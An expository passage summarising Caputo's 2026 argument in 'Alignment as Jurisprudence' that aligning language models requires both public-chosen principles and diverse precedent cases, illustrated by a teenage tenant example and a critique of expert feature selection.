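Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that precedents alone cannot settle a new case, because several rules can fit the same past decisions and still give different answers for the next one. Following the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he adds that any two cases are alike and unalike in endless ways, so someone has to decide which similarities matter. Suppose one precedent allows a detailed answer to an adult in a dispute with a landlord, and another refers a child with a question about employment to a lawyer.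 A 16-year-old tenant then asks for help. The request matches the first precedent by subject and the second by age. A k-NN program would follow whichever precedent was closer by its distance measure, much as the advice for the sixth pump depended on whether an engineer had included temperature in the comparison.

In Feng's process, the experts choose the important features at the start. Caputo objects that this builds their assumptions into everything that follows and leaves out groups they do not represent. He would have the public choose the principles first, then judge examples of how each one applies. To resolve conflicts between principles, he borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that judges need higher-order principles to decide which value prevails. One such principle is that officials should generally respect majority opinion, but much less when basic rights are at stake.

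Caputo also finds principles inadequate by themselves. A model told to be "just" must fill in the meaning from its training data, and it is hard to predict how it will apply the word in a new situation. Examples make the meaning more definite, so he recommends using both, illustrating each principle with cases from varied cultures and settings, including cases where two principles conflict. The proposal remains largely untested. Caputo reports that the case-based approach's developers had not yet used it to train or align a language model, so it is unknown whether a model would follow the principle behind a precedent or only copy the most similar reply.
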